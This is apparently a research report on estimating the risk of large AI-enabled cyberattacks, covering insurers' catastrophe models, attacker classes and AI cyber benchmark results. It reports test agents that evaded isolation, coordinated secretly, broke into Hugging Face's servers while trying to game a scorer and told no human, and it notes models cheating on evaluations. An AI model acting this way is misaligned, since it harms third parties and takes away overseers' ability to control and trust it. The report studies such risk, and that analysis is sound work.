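Attackers respond to defence. According to Guy Carpenter, better security made it harder for ransomware groups to charge victims for the return of their data, so the groups began stealing data as well. By the third quarter of 2023, more than 90% of ransomware claims involved stolen data. The modellers' view of the main threat has changed too. In a study reported by Carrier Management (2019), the most likely catastrophe was a widespread theft of data from a major email provider. By 2024, ransomware and other malware caused the largest losses in all three leading models. CyberCube itself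 argued that natural-catastrophe models could only be a template for cyber models (Intelligent Insurer, *Nat cat models can't be replicated in cyber modeling, says CyberCube*, 2020).

Modellers have more data on events that might have become catastrophes. CyberCube counted over 100 of these in six years, according to InsuranceERM (2023). Only seven cost insurers at least 1% of their cyber premiums, and only NotPetya cost at least 10%. To estimate how often something worse than NotPetya will happen, modellers have to judge how close the other events came to catastrophe and how far they could have spread. Guy Carpenter acknowledges that the models rely heavily on expert judgement and that no large catastrophe has yet tested them.

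### The same policies in three models

For *Behind the Firewall*, Guy Carpenter built a set of policies to represent the global market, with premiums of $16.6 billion in 2024, and ran it through all three models, leaving out ordinary claims. The last column below shows the estimated chance of insured losses above $10 billion, assuming that each curve follows a power law between its two published points.

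| Model | 1-in-50-year loss | 1-in-200-year loss | Yearly chance of more than $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberCube V5.5 | $24.9 billion | $45.6 billion | More than 2% |
| Cyence M7 | $9.3 billion | $24.1 billion | About 1.8% |
| Moody's V8 | $6.7 billion | $20.1 billion | About 1.2% |

In CyberCube's model, a loss of about $25 billion occurs once in 50 years on average, while in Cyence's a slightly smaller loss occurs once in 200 years. Guy Carpenter attributes the differences mainly to how many firms each modeled event affects, and partly to how often events happen. The vendors agree fairly closely on data theft, which has many precedents, and much less on cloud outages, which have few.

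Experience will not settle the disagreement soon. Each year without a major event is also informative, as a product director at Guidewire argues in the study, but it would take nearly 200 such years in a row for the evidence to favour a yearly risk of 0.5% over one of 2% by 20 to 1.

In 2023 Guy Carpenter thought the models were gradually converging (Carrier Management, 2023). But its *Refocusing the Lens* (2024) describes a test of updated versions on 50,000 sample policies, in which the modelled losses were "not necessarily converging". Guidewire had removed some of its most severe events to keep its extreme losses plausible. CyberCube had increased the number of firms that its largest events would reach, which raised its modelled losses. No cyber catastrophe had happened in the meantime to show which change was right.

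Guy Carpenter earns money from reinsurance and works with Guidewire, so it is not neutral, but few others have published comparisons. For *How Cyber Model Vendors See Their Role in Closing the Cyber Insurance Protection Gap*, Johansmeyer (2024) interviewed five people with experience of building these models. All five said they lacked relevant past events. One described their company's estimates as "pretty thick in the tail", while another said theirs might be lower than others'. Johansmeyer also writes that insurers may press vendors to change a modelled loss they think is too high or too low. One interviewee thought insurers were unfairly blaming the models while withholding data that could improve them. A US Treasury official said in 2023 that the models' reliability "has a long way to go".

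The cost of an event can be hard to estimate even after it happens. In October 2025, a software fault caused a 15-hour outage of Amazon's cloud service. CyberCube's preliminary estimate of the insured loss ranged from $38 million to $581 million, according to Business Wire.

### What insured losses leave out

An attack that causes $10 billion of insured losses is much larger than one that causes $10 billion of economic damage, because many firms have no cyber insurance and others have too little. According to Digital Insurance, the reinsurer Swiss Re found that large American companies have average cover of $120 million, and that about ten losses a year have exceeded that amount. Insured losses don't include losses above a company's cover or damage to public bodies without commercial cover.

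Many policies also exclude war, and some exclude state-backed attacks that cripple a country's essential services. Insurers might therefore refuse to pay claims from an attack like NotPetya today. A model that applied these exclusions correctly would show a small insured loss even if the attack caused enormous damage.

There is no reliable multiplier for converting insured losses into economic damage. Johansmeyer cites estimates from the insurance market Lloyd's of London that insurance would cover 7–13% of the damage from a major cloud outage or an attack on a widespread vulnerability. But Guy Carpenter (2025) puts the $9.9 billion catastrophe in the US curve at 2.5 to 3 times NotPetya's insured loss, which implies an insured loss of $3.3–4 billion for NotPetya, or between a quarter and a third of its estimated economic damage. The preliminary insured losses above are about half of the total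 damage in Johansmeyer's dataset for MOVEit and 3% for Change Healthcare.

On the Lloyd's figures, insurers would pay $0.7–1.3 billion for an attack that caused $10 billion of damage, or around $3 billion if they covered the same share of the damage as they did for NotPetya. These amounts are all below the 1-in-50-year loss in each of the three models, which suggests that the yearly chance of a large attack is above 2%. The published points don't show how far above, and the models don't separate attacks that depend on AI from other attacks.

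### More claims or one catastrophe

Most evidence from insurers about AI concerns ordinary claims. Coalition is a cyber insurer with more than 100,000 policyholders. Its *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) attributes 58% of its 2025 claims to compromised business email and fraudulent money transfers. In November 2026, *Coalition: AI Cyberattacks Could Raise Insurance Claims* (Underhill, 2026) reported that the company expected AI to make both kinds of claim more frequent, which could raise premiums. However, the claims report shows a 19% fall in the average cost of a claim. Coalition has an interest in presenting its customers as well protected, and they may not be typical.

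A rise in such claims would be expensive but would not in itself make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose an insurer has 100,000 customers, each with a 2% chance per year of a $100,000 claim. The expected cost is $200 million a year, and if the claims are independent, the actual cost will be within about 5% of that in most years. If the customers instead all share one weakness, with a 2% chance per year that an attacker uses it against everyone at once, the expected cost is still $200 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in about one year in fifty. If AI doubled the number of independent claims, the insurer could roughly double its premiums. But an insurer whose customers shared a weakness could be bankrupted by the first attack, before it had any claims from which to estimate the risk.

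This is why even large collections of claims give little information about catastrophes. According to Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026), the broker Willis analysed 5,500 claims from 2013 to 2026, for which insurers paid around $1 billion. That total is about a tenth of the cost of one large attack.

Premiums are not a good guide either, because they also depend on competition. Insurance Business' *Spy chiefs say AI cyberattacks are months away* (2026) cited a forecast that average premiums would fall by 11% in 2026. In the month the article was published, cybersecurity agencies in the United States and four allied countries warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months.

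### How insurers are adding AI

The vendors have begun to include AI in their models. In Version 10 of its model, Moody's adjusted its simulated attackers to account for faster exploit development, which Uddagiri thinks is probably due to AI tools. Uddagiri presents the adjustment as an improvement but gives no figure for its effect on the frequency of catastrophes.

CyberCube has sorted possible AI losses into six "event families": legal liability from how an AI system is built, wrong output, harmful automated decisions, physical damage, attacks that use AI, and failures in AI technology that many firms share. Large AI-powered attacks don't all belong to one family. A criminal's AI-assisted worm would be an attack that uses AI, and the compromise of a widely used AI model would be a failure of shared technology. Laux and colleagues list the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform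 for sharing AI models, under automated decisions because an OpenAI agent carried it out on its own initiative during a test.

The families are a classification, and to use them in a catastrophe model, CyberCube would have to give each one simulated events, frequencies and losses. It would also need data that insurers mostly don't have. Laux and colleagues point out that an outside scan can show that a company uses Anthropic's Claude, but not easily what for. It is also unsettled who would pay. Hinton (2026), in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*, notes that CyberCube printed a grid of the six families against eleven types of policy and left every square blank for insurers to fill in.

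Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reported in August 2026 that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were among the insurers reviewing their policy wording. One difficulty is that an AI agent may cause a loss by using access its owner gave it, with no conventional attacker. Most insurers were clarifying their existing cover, but some in the industry were discussing exclusions for events in which one AI model contributes to losses at many organisations. Such an exclusion would remove the correlated losses most relevant to a large attack from the insured total, so the modelled risk would fall even if the real risk had risen. Reuters also found that insurers have relatively little claims data on losses caused by AI, which makes the risk hard to price.

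### What insurers could supply

Insurers could pool their claims data. This is practical, since NetDiligence (2025) has already analysed 10,402 claims, but large insurers may regard their own data as a competitive advantage. The most useful records for catastrophe models would link all the claims from one event and state what software the victims shared, how long they were out of action and how much of the loss was uninsured. Insurers, like investigators, would also need a standard way to describe AI's role. Without one, Swiss Re's figure that a quarter of breaches in early 2026 were AI-enabled (also reported by Digital Insurance) could include anything from a fraudulent email drafted by a chatbot to an intrusion run by an agent.

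Vendors could publish the frequency they assign to each broad type of event, with the evidence and the range of expert opinion behind it. They fear that competitors would copy their methods. But one of Johansmeyer's interviewees, whose company models only the likelihood of certain extreme events, said customers began to trust its model after the company showed them every step. Moody's could also run Version 10 with and without its adjustment for faster exploit development. The difference between the two curves would estimate part of AI's marginal risk, and outsiders could then challenge the assumption behind it.

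The models also need tests against past events. A vendor could take the version of its model that it was selling before the MOVEit thefts, simulate an attack on MOVEit, and compare the predicted victims and losses with the actual claims. Independent estimates of an attack's financial impact would help. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, for example, put the impact of the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at about £1.9 billion, a figure Uddagiri cites.

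Such tests can check the steps that lead to a 1-in-200-year loss, though they can't confirm the loss itself. If seven of about 100 potentially catastrophic events led to significant claims, as CyberCube's count suggests, the 95% interval for that share is roughly 3% to 14%. If a third of such events led to significant claims in a vendor's model, the vendor would need a good explanation. With enough cases, vendors could make the same comparison separately for attacks that relied on AI.

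## How many attackers there are and what they would attempt

The frequency that an insurer assigns to a simulated attack depends on how often somebody attempts such an attack and how often the attempt succeeds. AI could change one without changing the other, so they have to be estimated separately. A serious attempt here is one that could cause at least $10 billion in damage if it succeeded. The rate of serious attempts depends on how many attackers there are, what share of them are willing to make one, and how often each willing attacker tries. Researchers have rough counts of attackers and some evidence from old worms about their willingness. Since July 2026 they have also had a clear case of an attack that no person intended.

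### Five classes of attacker

Researchers at RAND defined five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind an operation. Halstead and Righetti used these levels to define five threat actor classes, TA1 to TA5. An attacker's class matches the highest level it can reach, so a TA3 group can carry out OC3 operations and anything simpler.

| Class | Most demanding operation it can carry out | Examples | Estimated number |
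|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | About 1 million |
| TA2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 |
| TA3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations | 100–1,000 |
| TA4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | North Korea, Iran | 10–50 |
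| TA5 | 1,000 leading specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

The estimated numbers of attackers come from a small survey by Halstead and Righetti. It had 21 respondents in its first round and 17 in its second, and 13 in each round were skilled forecasters rather than security specialists. The ranges for TA2 and TA3 each span a factor of ten, and any error in them directly affects the estimated number of attempts.

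The classes are also a considerable simplification. Halstead and Righetti assume that all members of a class are equally capable, and they count each state as one actor however many hacking teams it runs. Classes describe attackers, who can also carry out attacks below their class. North Korea and Russia belong to the top two classes, OC4 and OC5, but North Korea's WannaCry and Russia's NotPetya were not operations at either level.

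The size of a class matters because a tiny share of a large group can still be several people. Suppose that in every class, one actor in 100,000 is willing to release a destructive worm in a given year. The chance that a class of N actors has at least one willing member is then 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ᴺ. This chance is over 99.9% for a million hobbyists, 39% for 50,000 professionals, 0.5% for 500 organised groups and 0.005% for five states.

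Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents for the chance that at least one member of each class would be willing. The answer depends on both the size of the class and the attitudes of its members, so two respondents could disagree without knowing which they disagreed about. Halstead and Righetti later thought that a separate term for the number of actors might have been better. It would also distinguish one willing hobbyist from ten, a difference that the chance of "at least one" largely hides.

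### What past attackers wanted

The best evidence about willingness comes from the years when worms were easy to write. Halstead and Righetti looked for the motives behind the 17 worms in Johansmeyer's 2024 data. Money was clearly the motive for four worms and possibly for two more. Two worms clearly had narrow targets. Nobody knows the motive for five, though Halstead and Righetti doubt that it was money because those worms offered no obvious way to make any.

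Individuals seem to have had the least practical aims. ILOVEYOU's creator apparently wanted to prove his skill, and the authorities suspected the same of the creator of the 2004 worm Sasser. The creator of the 1999 worm Melissa claimed that its damage was an accident. Organised groups had clearer aims. Indian hackers released Yaha to retaliate against Pakistani hackers, and a Russian crime group used the Storm Worm to sell attacks on websites. North Korea apparently wanted money from WannaCry, while Russia wanted to damage Ukraine with NotPetya. These comparisons rest on few cases, because the class of attacker is unknown or uncertain for nine of the 17 worms.

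Attackers' intentions also don't reliably predict the damage they cause. Russia designed NotPetya to confine the damage to Ukraine, but the worm even hurt companies in Russia, and much of its cost may have been accidental. An estimate therefore has to include people who would risk causing a large attack as well as those who want one, and the first group is probably bigger.

Criminals have good reasons to avoid an attack they can't control. One is fear of prosecution, which apparently held back the makers of Conficker. Russia rarely prosecutes its cybercriminals, but it arrested members of the DarkSide group after their attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, caused a diplomatic incident. Another ransomware group, BlackMatter, avoided certain sectors for this reason. A worm is also an awkward way to collect ransoms, because the attacker has to negotiate with many victims. Halstead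 and Righetti know of no criminal group that has released a worm designed to damage as many systems as possible. Terrorists might care less about prosecution, but no terrorist group is known to have launched a major worm either.

States have different reasons for restraint. A worm may spread back to the country that released it or to that country's allies, and other governments may retaliate. Skilled hackers are also more useful for espionage, which governments tolerate far more than destruction. These reasons are weaker in wartime, and Russia released NotPetya during its conflict with Ukraine. But Russia has not used a worm since, despite fighting a much larger war there. It may be holding back, lack suitable exploits or prefer to use them for spying.

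North Korea is the hardest case to judge. It needs money because of sanctions, and it has little internet infrastructure of its own to lose. But WannaCry's payment addresses received only about $250,000, while North Korean hackers took up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange in one targeted theft. A government that wants money would choose targeted theft, unless it concluded that WannaCry had failed only because of its coding errors.

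People can draw very different conclusions from the evidence. Halstead and Righetti estimate a 4% yearly chance that at least one TA3 group would be willing, while the median estimate among the forecasters they surveyed was 90%.

### Willing but unable

An attack needs an actor who is both willing and able. If willingness and ability are independent, the average number of such actors is the size of the class × the share willing × the share able. In the example above, a million hobbyists include ten willing ones. If no hobbyist can write a good enough worm, the average is zero. An AI model that enabled one hobbyist in ten would raise it to one a year. The same model would barely change the number of able states in TA5, because those states already have the ability.

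Lowering the skill barrier therefore adds the most attackers for the kinds of attack that many people are willing to carry out but few are able to. This is why Halstead and Righetti worry about AI that can write powerful exploits. From 1998 to 2005, individuals launched between four and nine worms for destructive reasons, or roughly one a year. Better security then put such attacks beyond most individuals but probably did not change what they wanted.

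AI can also increase the number of attempts per attacker, which a count of attackers does not capture. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, described reports in August 2026 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were launching more than twice as many attacks with AI as before, but China is still one actor in Halstead and Righetti's count. The center also cites an argument that automation makes small targets, such as local water systems, worth attacking because one attacker can work on many at once. Most of these attempts would cause far less than $10 billion in damage, so the rate of serious attempts has not necessarily doubled too.

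Nobody can observe whether people who have never been able to attack would be willing to. Someone who has never released a worm may lack the desire, the skill or both, and the record looks the same in each case. The hobbyists of 2003 are an imperfect guide to those of today. Most of their worms did not destroy data, so the hobbyists may have expected to cause only a nuisance. Far more people are also online now, and potential attackers have seen others go to prison.

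The Shadow Brokers' leak of 2017 gave anyone powerful exploits for free, which made it a rare test of whether hobbyists would use them in a major attack. If hobbyists had been willing and had lacked only the exploits, at least one might have released a major worm. In Johansmeyer's data, both of the worms that followed came from states. Hobbyists may have been less willing than the head counts suggest, or may still have lacked other skills. They may also have had too little time, since a patch was available and WannaCry gave everyone a reason to install it. The case is inconclusive, but it is a reason to doubt that a million hobbyists guarantee an attack as soon as the tools exist.

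### Attackers who change their plans

Even a good estimate of the attempt rate can become wrong when somebody acts on it. This problem came up when the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of bioterrorism using a long tree of possible events, in which experts gave a probability for each choice the terrorists might make. The US National Research Council objected in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) that terrorists choose their actions in response to defences, so a model should not treat those choices like random failures in a machine.

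In the same year the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, which American agencies used to decide which sites to protect. Threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability the chance that it succeeds, and consequence the damage. The basic equation for cyberattacks has the same form. Cox argued that the three terms are correlated, because attackers prefer weak and valuable targets, and that multiplying separate averages ignores this. He also argued that the numbers are subjective and that ranking sites by their scores does not show how best to divide a budget among them.

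One alternative is game theory, which works out the best choice for each side given the choices of the other. Its standard form assumes that each side knows a lot about what the other wants. Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks proposed in 2009, drops that assumption. The defender lists the aims and beliefs the attacker might have, gives each a probability, and calculates the best target for each possible attacker. To get the chance of an attack on a particular target, the defender adds up the probabilities of the attackers who would choose it. The defender repeats the calculation for every defence under consideration.

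In an invented example, an attacker makes one attempt a year on one of two targets. An attack on target A has a 10% chance of success and would cause $20 billion in damage if it succeeded. For target B, the figures are 15% and $10 billion. The defender thinks there is a 60% chance that the attacker wants to cause the most damage on average and would choose A, and a 40% chance that the attacker mainly wants to succeed and would choose B. The defender can afford a measure that halves the chance of success at A.

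| Situation | Chance of attack on A | Chance of attack on B | Expected damage | Chance of a large attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new defence | 60% | 40% | $1.8 billion | 12% |
| A defended, attacker's choice assumed fixed | 60% | 40% | $1.2 billion | 9% |
| A defended, attacker chooses again | 0% | 100% | $1.5 billion | 15% |

With A better defended, both kinds of attacker prefer B. Expected damage falls half as much as the fixed model predicts, and the chance of a large attack rises. If the defender instead halves the chance of success at B, both kinds choose A. The chance of a large attack falls to 10%, but expected damage rises to $2 billion. Which target to protect depends on whether the defender cares more about reducing expected damage or the chance of a large attack.

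Adversarial risk analysis still needs someone to supply the 60% and the 40%, and real attackers may follow habit rather than work out their best option. Supporters of the older method can also reply that experts already allow for adaptation when they estimate the chance of an attack. That is reasonable for a single estimate, but the experts would need to give new figures for every defence a government might consider, and the 2008 dispute was largely about models that kept the old figures.

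Attackers can switch AI models as well as targets. The Center for AI Safety cites Taiwanese researchers who found that Chinese hacking groups mostly used DeepSeek, a Chinese model that is cheap to run and has fewer restrictions, although some had succeeded with American models. If a developer blocks an attacker who then moves to another model, the developer records less misuse, but the total number of attempts may hardly change.

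### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what they did as dangerous actions "that no human directed". The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a software flaw to obtain a hidden code. OpenAI ran the test with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products to find out what the models could do.

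Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of agents were launched. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, about a week after the main attack.

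METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of the test's 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had the hidden code, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and took part anyway. According to the Center for AI Safety, none of the 1,200 agents alerted a person.

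A model built on attackers' motives would have missed this event. OpenAI did not want to attack Hugging Face, so its willingness was zero, and multiplying that by any capability gives zero risk. The agents don't fit any of the five classes either. Their goal was to pass a test, which an analyst looking for Hugging Face's enemies would not have considered. Prosecution can deter the company that runs the agents, but it is unlikely to deter the agents themselves.

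Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had also acknowledged cases in which their models accessed real systems without permission. These three companies traced their incidents to test environments that had internet access by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions. The difference matters for an estimate because better configuration should make the first kind of incident rarer, but the second may become more common as agents become more capable. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them. None of the reported damage comes close to $10 billion.

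### Measuring exposure instead of motive

For attacks without human intent, an analyst can replace the number of willing attackers with a measure of exposure, much as aviation safety analysts count accidents per flight hour. The calculation becomes:

expected large attacks per year = agent-hours per year × incidents per agent-hour × share of incidents that become large attacks.

As an invented example, if agents ran for a billion hours a year with one incident every 10 million hours, there would be 100 incidents a year. If one incident in 10,000 became a large attack, there would be an average of 0.01 large attacks a year, or about a 1% chance of at least one in a given year.

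Published figures allow a crude estimate of incidents per test run. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson) reported that Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, or about two per 100,000 runs. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) describes a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8% (95% interval about 4% to 15%).

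The second rate is almost 4,000 times the first, but they measure different things, because breaking into an organisation is a narrower category than unauthorised action. Anthropic also intended its agents to have no internet access, and only a few runs had it, by mistake. Most of the 141,006 runs therefore gave the agent no way to reach an outside system, and a more useful denominator would be the number of runs that did.

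The number of incidents is uncertain too. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reported that Anthropic later found a fourth incident that its AI-assisted search had missed. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told Gallagher and colleagues that Anthropic had found its incidents only because it started looking, and that nobody knows how widespread such hacking is. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Many of these may be trivial, and the rate will depend heavily on which ones count as incidents.

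Even a perfect count would leave the largest uncertainty, which is what share of incidents become large attacks. If none of 100 independent incidents had become a large attack, that share could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. With another 100 incidents a year, a 3% share would mean a 95% chance of at least one large attack annually. The same evidence would also be compatible with a risk close to zero.

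The agents in the Hugging Face attack were not independent. Counting the attack as 700 incidents would exaggerate how often such attacks begin, and counting it as one would hide how far it spread, so an analyst should record the number of separate outbreaks and the number of agents in each. An analyst also should not apply the same attack rate to all agent-hours. OpenAI found that the agents behind most of the activity had used unusually large amounts of reasoning on tasks that seemed impossible. An hour spent on such a task, with weak safeguards, is probably much riskier than an hour spent on a customer's spreadsheet.

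Flight hours are also an imperfect comparison because AI agents may look for ways around a safeguard, while a worn part does not try to evade inspection. OpenAI rebuilt the internal service that its agents had been misusing in early July, and the agents soon found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. A new safeguard may therefore reduce the measured rate less than its designers expect. The methods for adaptive attackers also apply here, with the agent's score in place of a criminal's profit.

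### Studies that would supply the attempt rate

AI companies could publish how many users they caught attempting serious cyber misuse, how they detected them, and how many users they have in total. They could estimate how many they missed by comparing the lists from two independent detection methods. If one method finds 200 offenders, another finds 150, and 30 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000. If both methods look for the same signs, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. These figures would also leave out people who run a downloaded model on their own computers, because no company can count them.

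Companies would need to report every incident involving their agents and the agents' hours of use, broken down by model, type of task, safeguards and internet access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. OpenAI told ITPro that the field has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour and that the company was developing a framework. A common definition of an incident would be the most valuable part of such a standard, because without one the companies' incident rates could not be compared or combined.

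Criminal markets could show whether more people are trying to attack. Researchers could count the distinct buyers of malware and stolen access each month, and check whether newcomers start to buy or sell more advanced tools. Prices are harder to interpret because they fall when supply grows and rise when demand does, and they can be almost meaningless. The Shadow Brokers asked for $560 million for their collection of stolen tools and received bids of about $1,000, partly because bidders could not tell exactly what they would get and would not get their money back if they lost.

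Surveys of hackers could not measure willingness directly if it is as rare as one in 100,000. A survey of 10,000 hobbyists would have a 90% chance of including no willing person, and if 1% of them said yes as a joke, 100 people would be counted as willing. Researchers could instead interview convicted attackers, and people who had the means to attack but decided against it, to learn how much the decision depended on the fear of arrest, the likely harm to strangers and the effort involved. AI reduces the effort, so the attempt rate could rise quickly if people held back mainly because an attack was too much work. It might rise much less if they held back because of the harm or the risk of prison.

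## From AI test results to the chance that an attack succeeds

Most recent work on AI-powered attacks concerns the chance of success, because researchers can test AI models much more easily than they can count or question criminals. By December 2026, the best models could take over a well-secured simulated network in every completed run. But nobody has measured how often they would succeed against real organisations whose staff were trying to stop them. Risk models therefore rely on experts' judgements of what the test scores imply about real attacks.

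### Tests of individual skills

Murray and colleagues base their estimates on two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and the time the fastest human team needed for each task is a rough measure of its difficulty. BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws, and the model has to detect, exploit or patch them. In 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55% of the Cybench tasks, while the best score on BountyBench was 12.5%.

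Some tests are narrower still. ExploitBench measures whether a model can write a working exploit for a vulnerability that the tester supplies, so a high score doesn't show that the model could have found the vulnerability. British and American government evaluators used it for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a set of 95 narrow tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates on the expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 48.6% for Opus 4.7.

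AI models can improve very quickly at a single skill. When Anthropic tested its models on flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181. If both models had the same number of attempts, Mythos Preview's success rate was about 90 times as high.

The chance of a successful attack may rise by much less. Suppose the chance of producing a working exploit rises from 0.5% to 45%. An attacker with no other way into a network would get in 90 times as often. If the attacker could also try stolen passwords, with an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of getting in would only about double, from 30% to 62%, because the attacker could already often get in without an exploit.

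### Tests on simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network where a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. Ranges test whether a model can combine many skills and recover from mistakes, which separate tasks cannot show. The table shows results AISI published in May 2026 for its first two ranges, and its December results for a harder one, Zero Energy.

| Range | What it simulates | Successful runs |
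|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Attack on a small, weakly defended company network, in 32 steps | Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Attack on an industrial control system, in 7 steps | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Attack on a hardened company network with no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly increase the chance of completing a long attack. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, a 30% chance of finishing would mean 96.3% reliability at each step, and a 60% chance would mean 98.4%. But each model had only ten runs, so the real difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is uncertain. The 95% interval for the chance of finishing is about 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5 and 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview.

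AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the December result as a rapid advance since April, when Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. The designers of Zero Energy had not deliberately left any route open, so the models had to find their own. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools to do this. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for the newer model, possibly for its fastest run. At $168 a run, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts.

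Mathur reports the run counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and notes that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 74% to 100% for its success rate on this network. The runs provide little evidence about its success rate on other networks, because all twelve were on the same one. To estimate the share of companies a model could break into, AISI would need to test it on many different networks, even if only once on each.

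The FrontierCyber tests from Irregular, a company that tests AI models, instead give the model real, current software and hardware with no planted flaw. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol had a success rate of 14% on tasks labelled easy and 15% on those labelled medium, while GPT-6 Astra's rates were 63% and 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on the easy tasks, so the labels may not reflect what is hard for an AI model. This matters for any risk model that ranks tasks by difficulty and assumes an AI model that can do the harder ones can also do the easier ones.

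### What the simulations leave out

Zero Energy had automated security software on its computers, but no security team watching for intruders. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, which made the test easier than AISI intended, though they still had no passwords. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, whereas most companies rely on the cloud.

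The goal was also simpler than a real attacker's. AISI told the models to take control of one part of the network. Someone who wanted to cause $10 billion in damage would have to choose targets, decide when to act and perhaps stay hidden for months. A 15-hour run gives little evidence of whether a model could do all this.

Other features of the tests may make the models look weaker than they are, and AISI called its December findings "a floor, not a ceiling" for reasons like these. In the earlier ranges, models completed more steps when they could use more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview averaged about 22 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones with 100 million tokens. Better software around the model, or a skilled person guiding it, could also help.

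A score can also be too high because the model cheated, for example by using a shortcut that exists only in the test. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. However, much of hacking also consists of finding unintended routes, so evaluators have to read the record of a run to decide whether a success would carry over outside the test.

AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Most attackers would have to get around them or wait for an open model, whose developer publishes its weights. AISI found that the best open models in mid-2026 performed about as well as the closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, tests of closed models show what anyone will be able to run without safeguards a few months later. AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the more recent advances of Mythos Preview and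 GPT-5.5.

Some of these differences make the success rate on Zero Energy higher than it would be on an average company's network, and others make it lower, so nobody can say which rate is higher overall. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

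### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI's method, which Murray and colleagues apply to cyberattacks, is the most detailed published attempt to estimate risk from test scores. The first of its six steps is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. The nine scenarios range from hobbyists sending deceptive messages to steal passwords or money (phishing) to the most capable states carrying out espionage. In two pairs, the scenarios differ mainly in the size of the target, to explore whether AI lets attackers take on larger organisations.

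In the second step, the researchers divide each scenario into four risk factors, the first four terms of the basic equation. They divide the chance of success further using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network, moving through it and stealing data. A scenario includes only the tactics whose failure would stop the attack.

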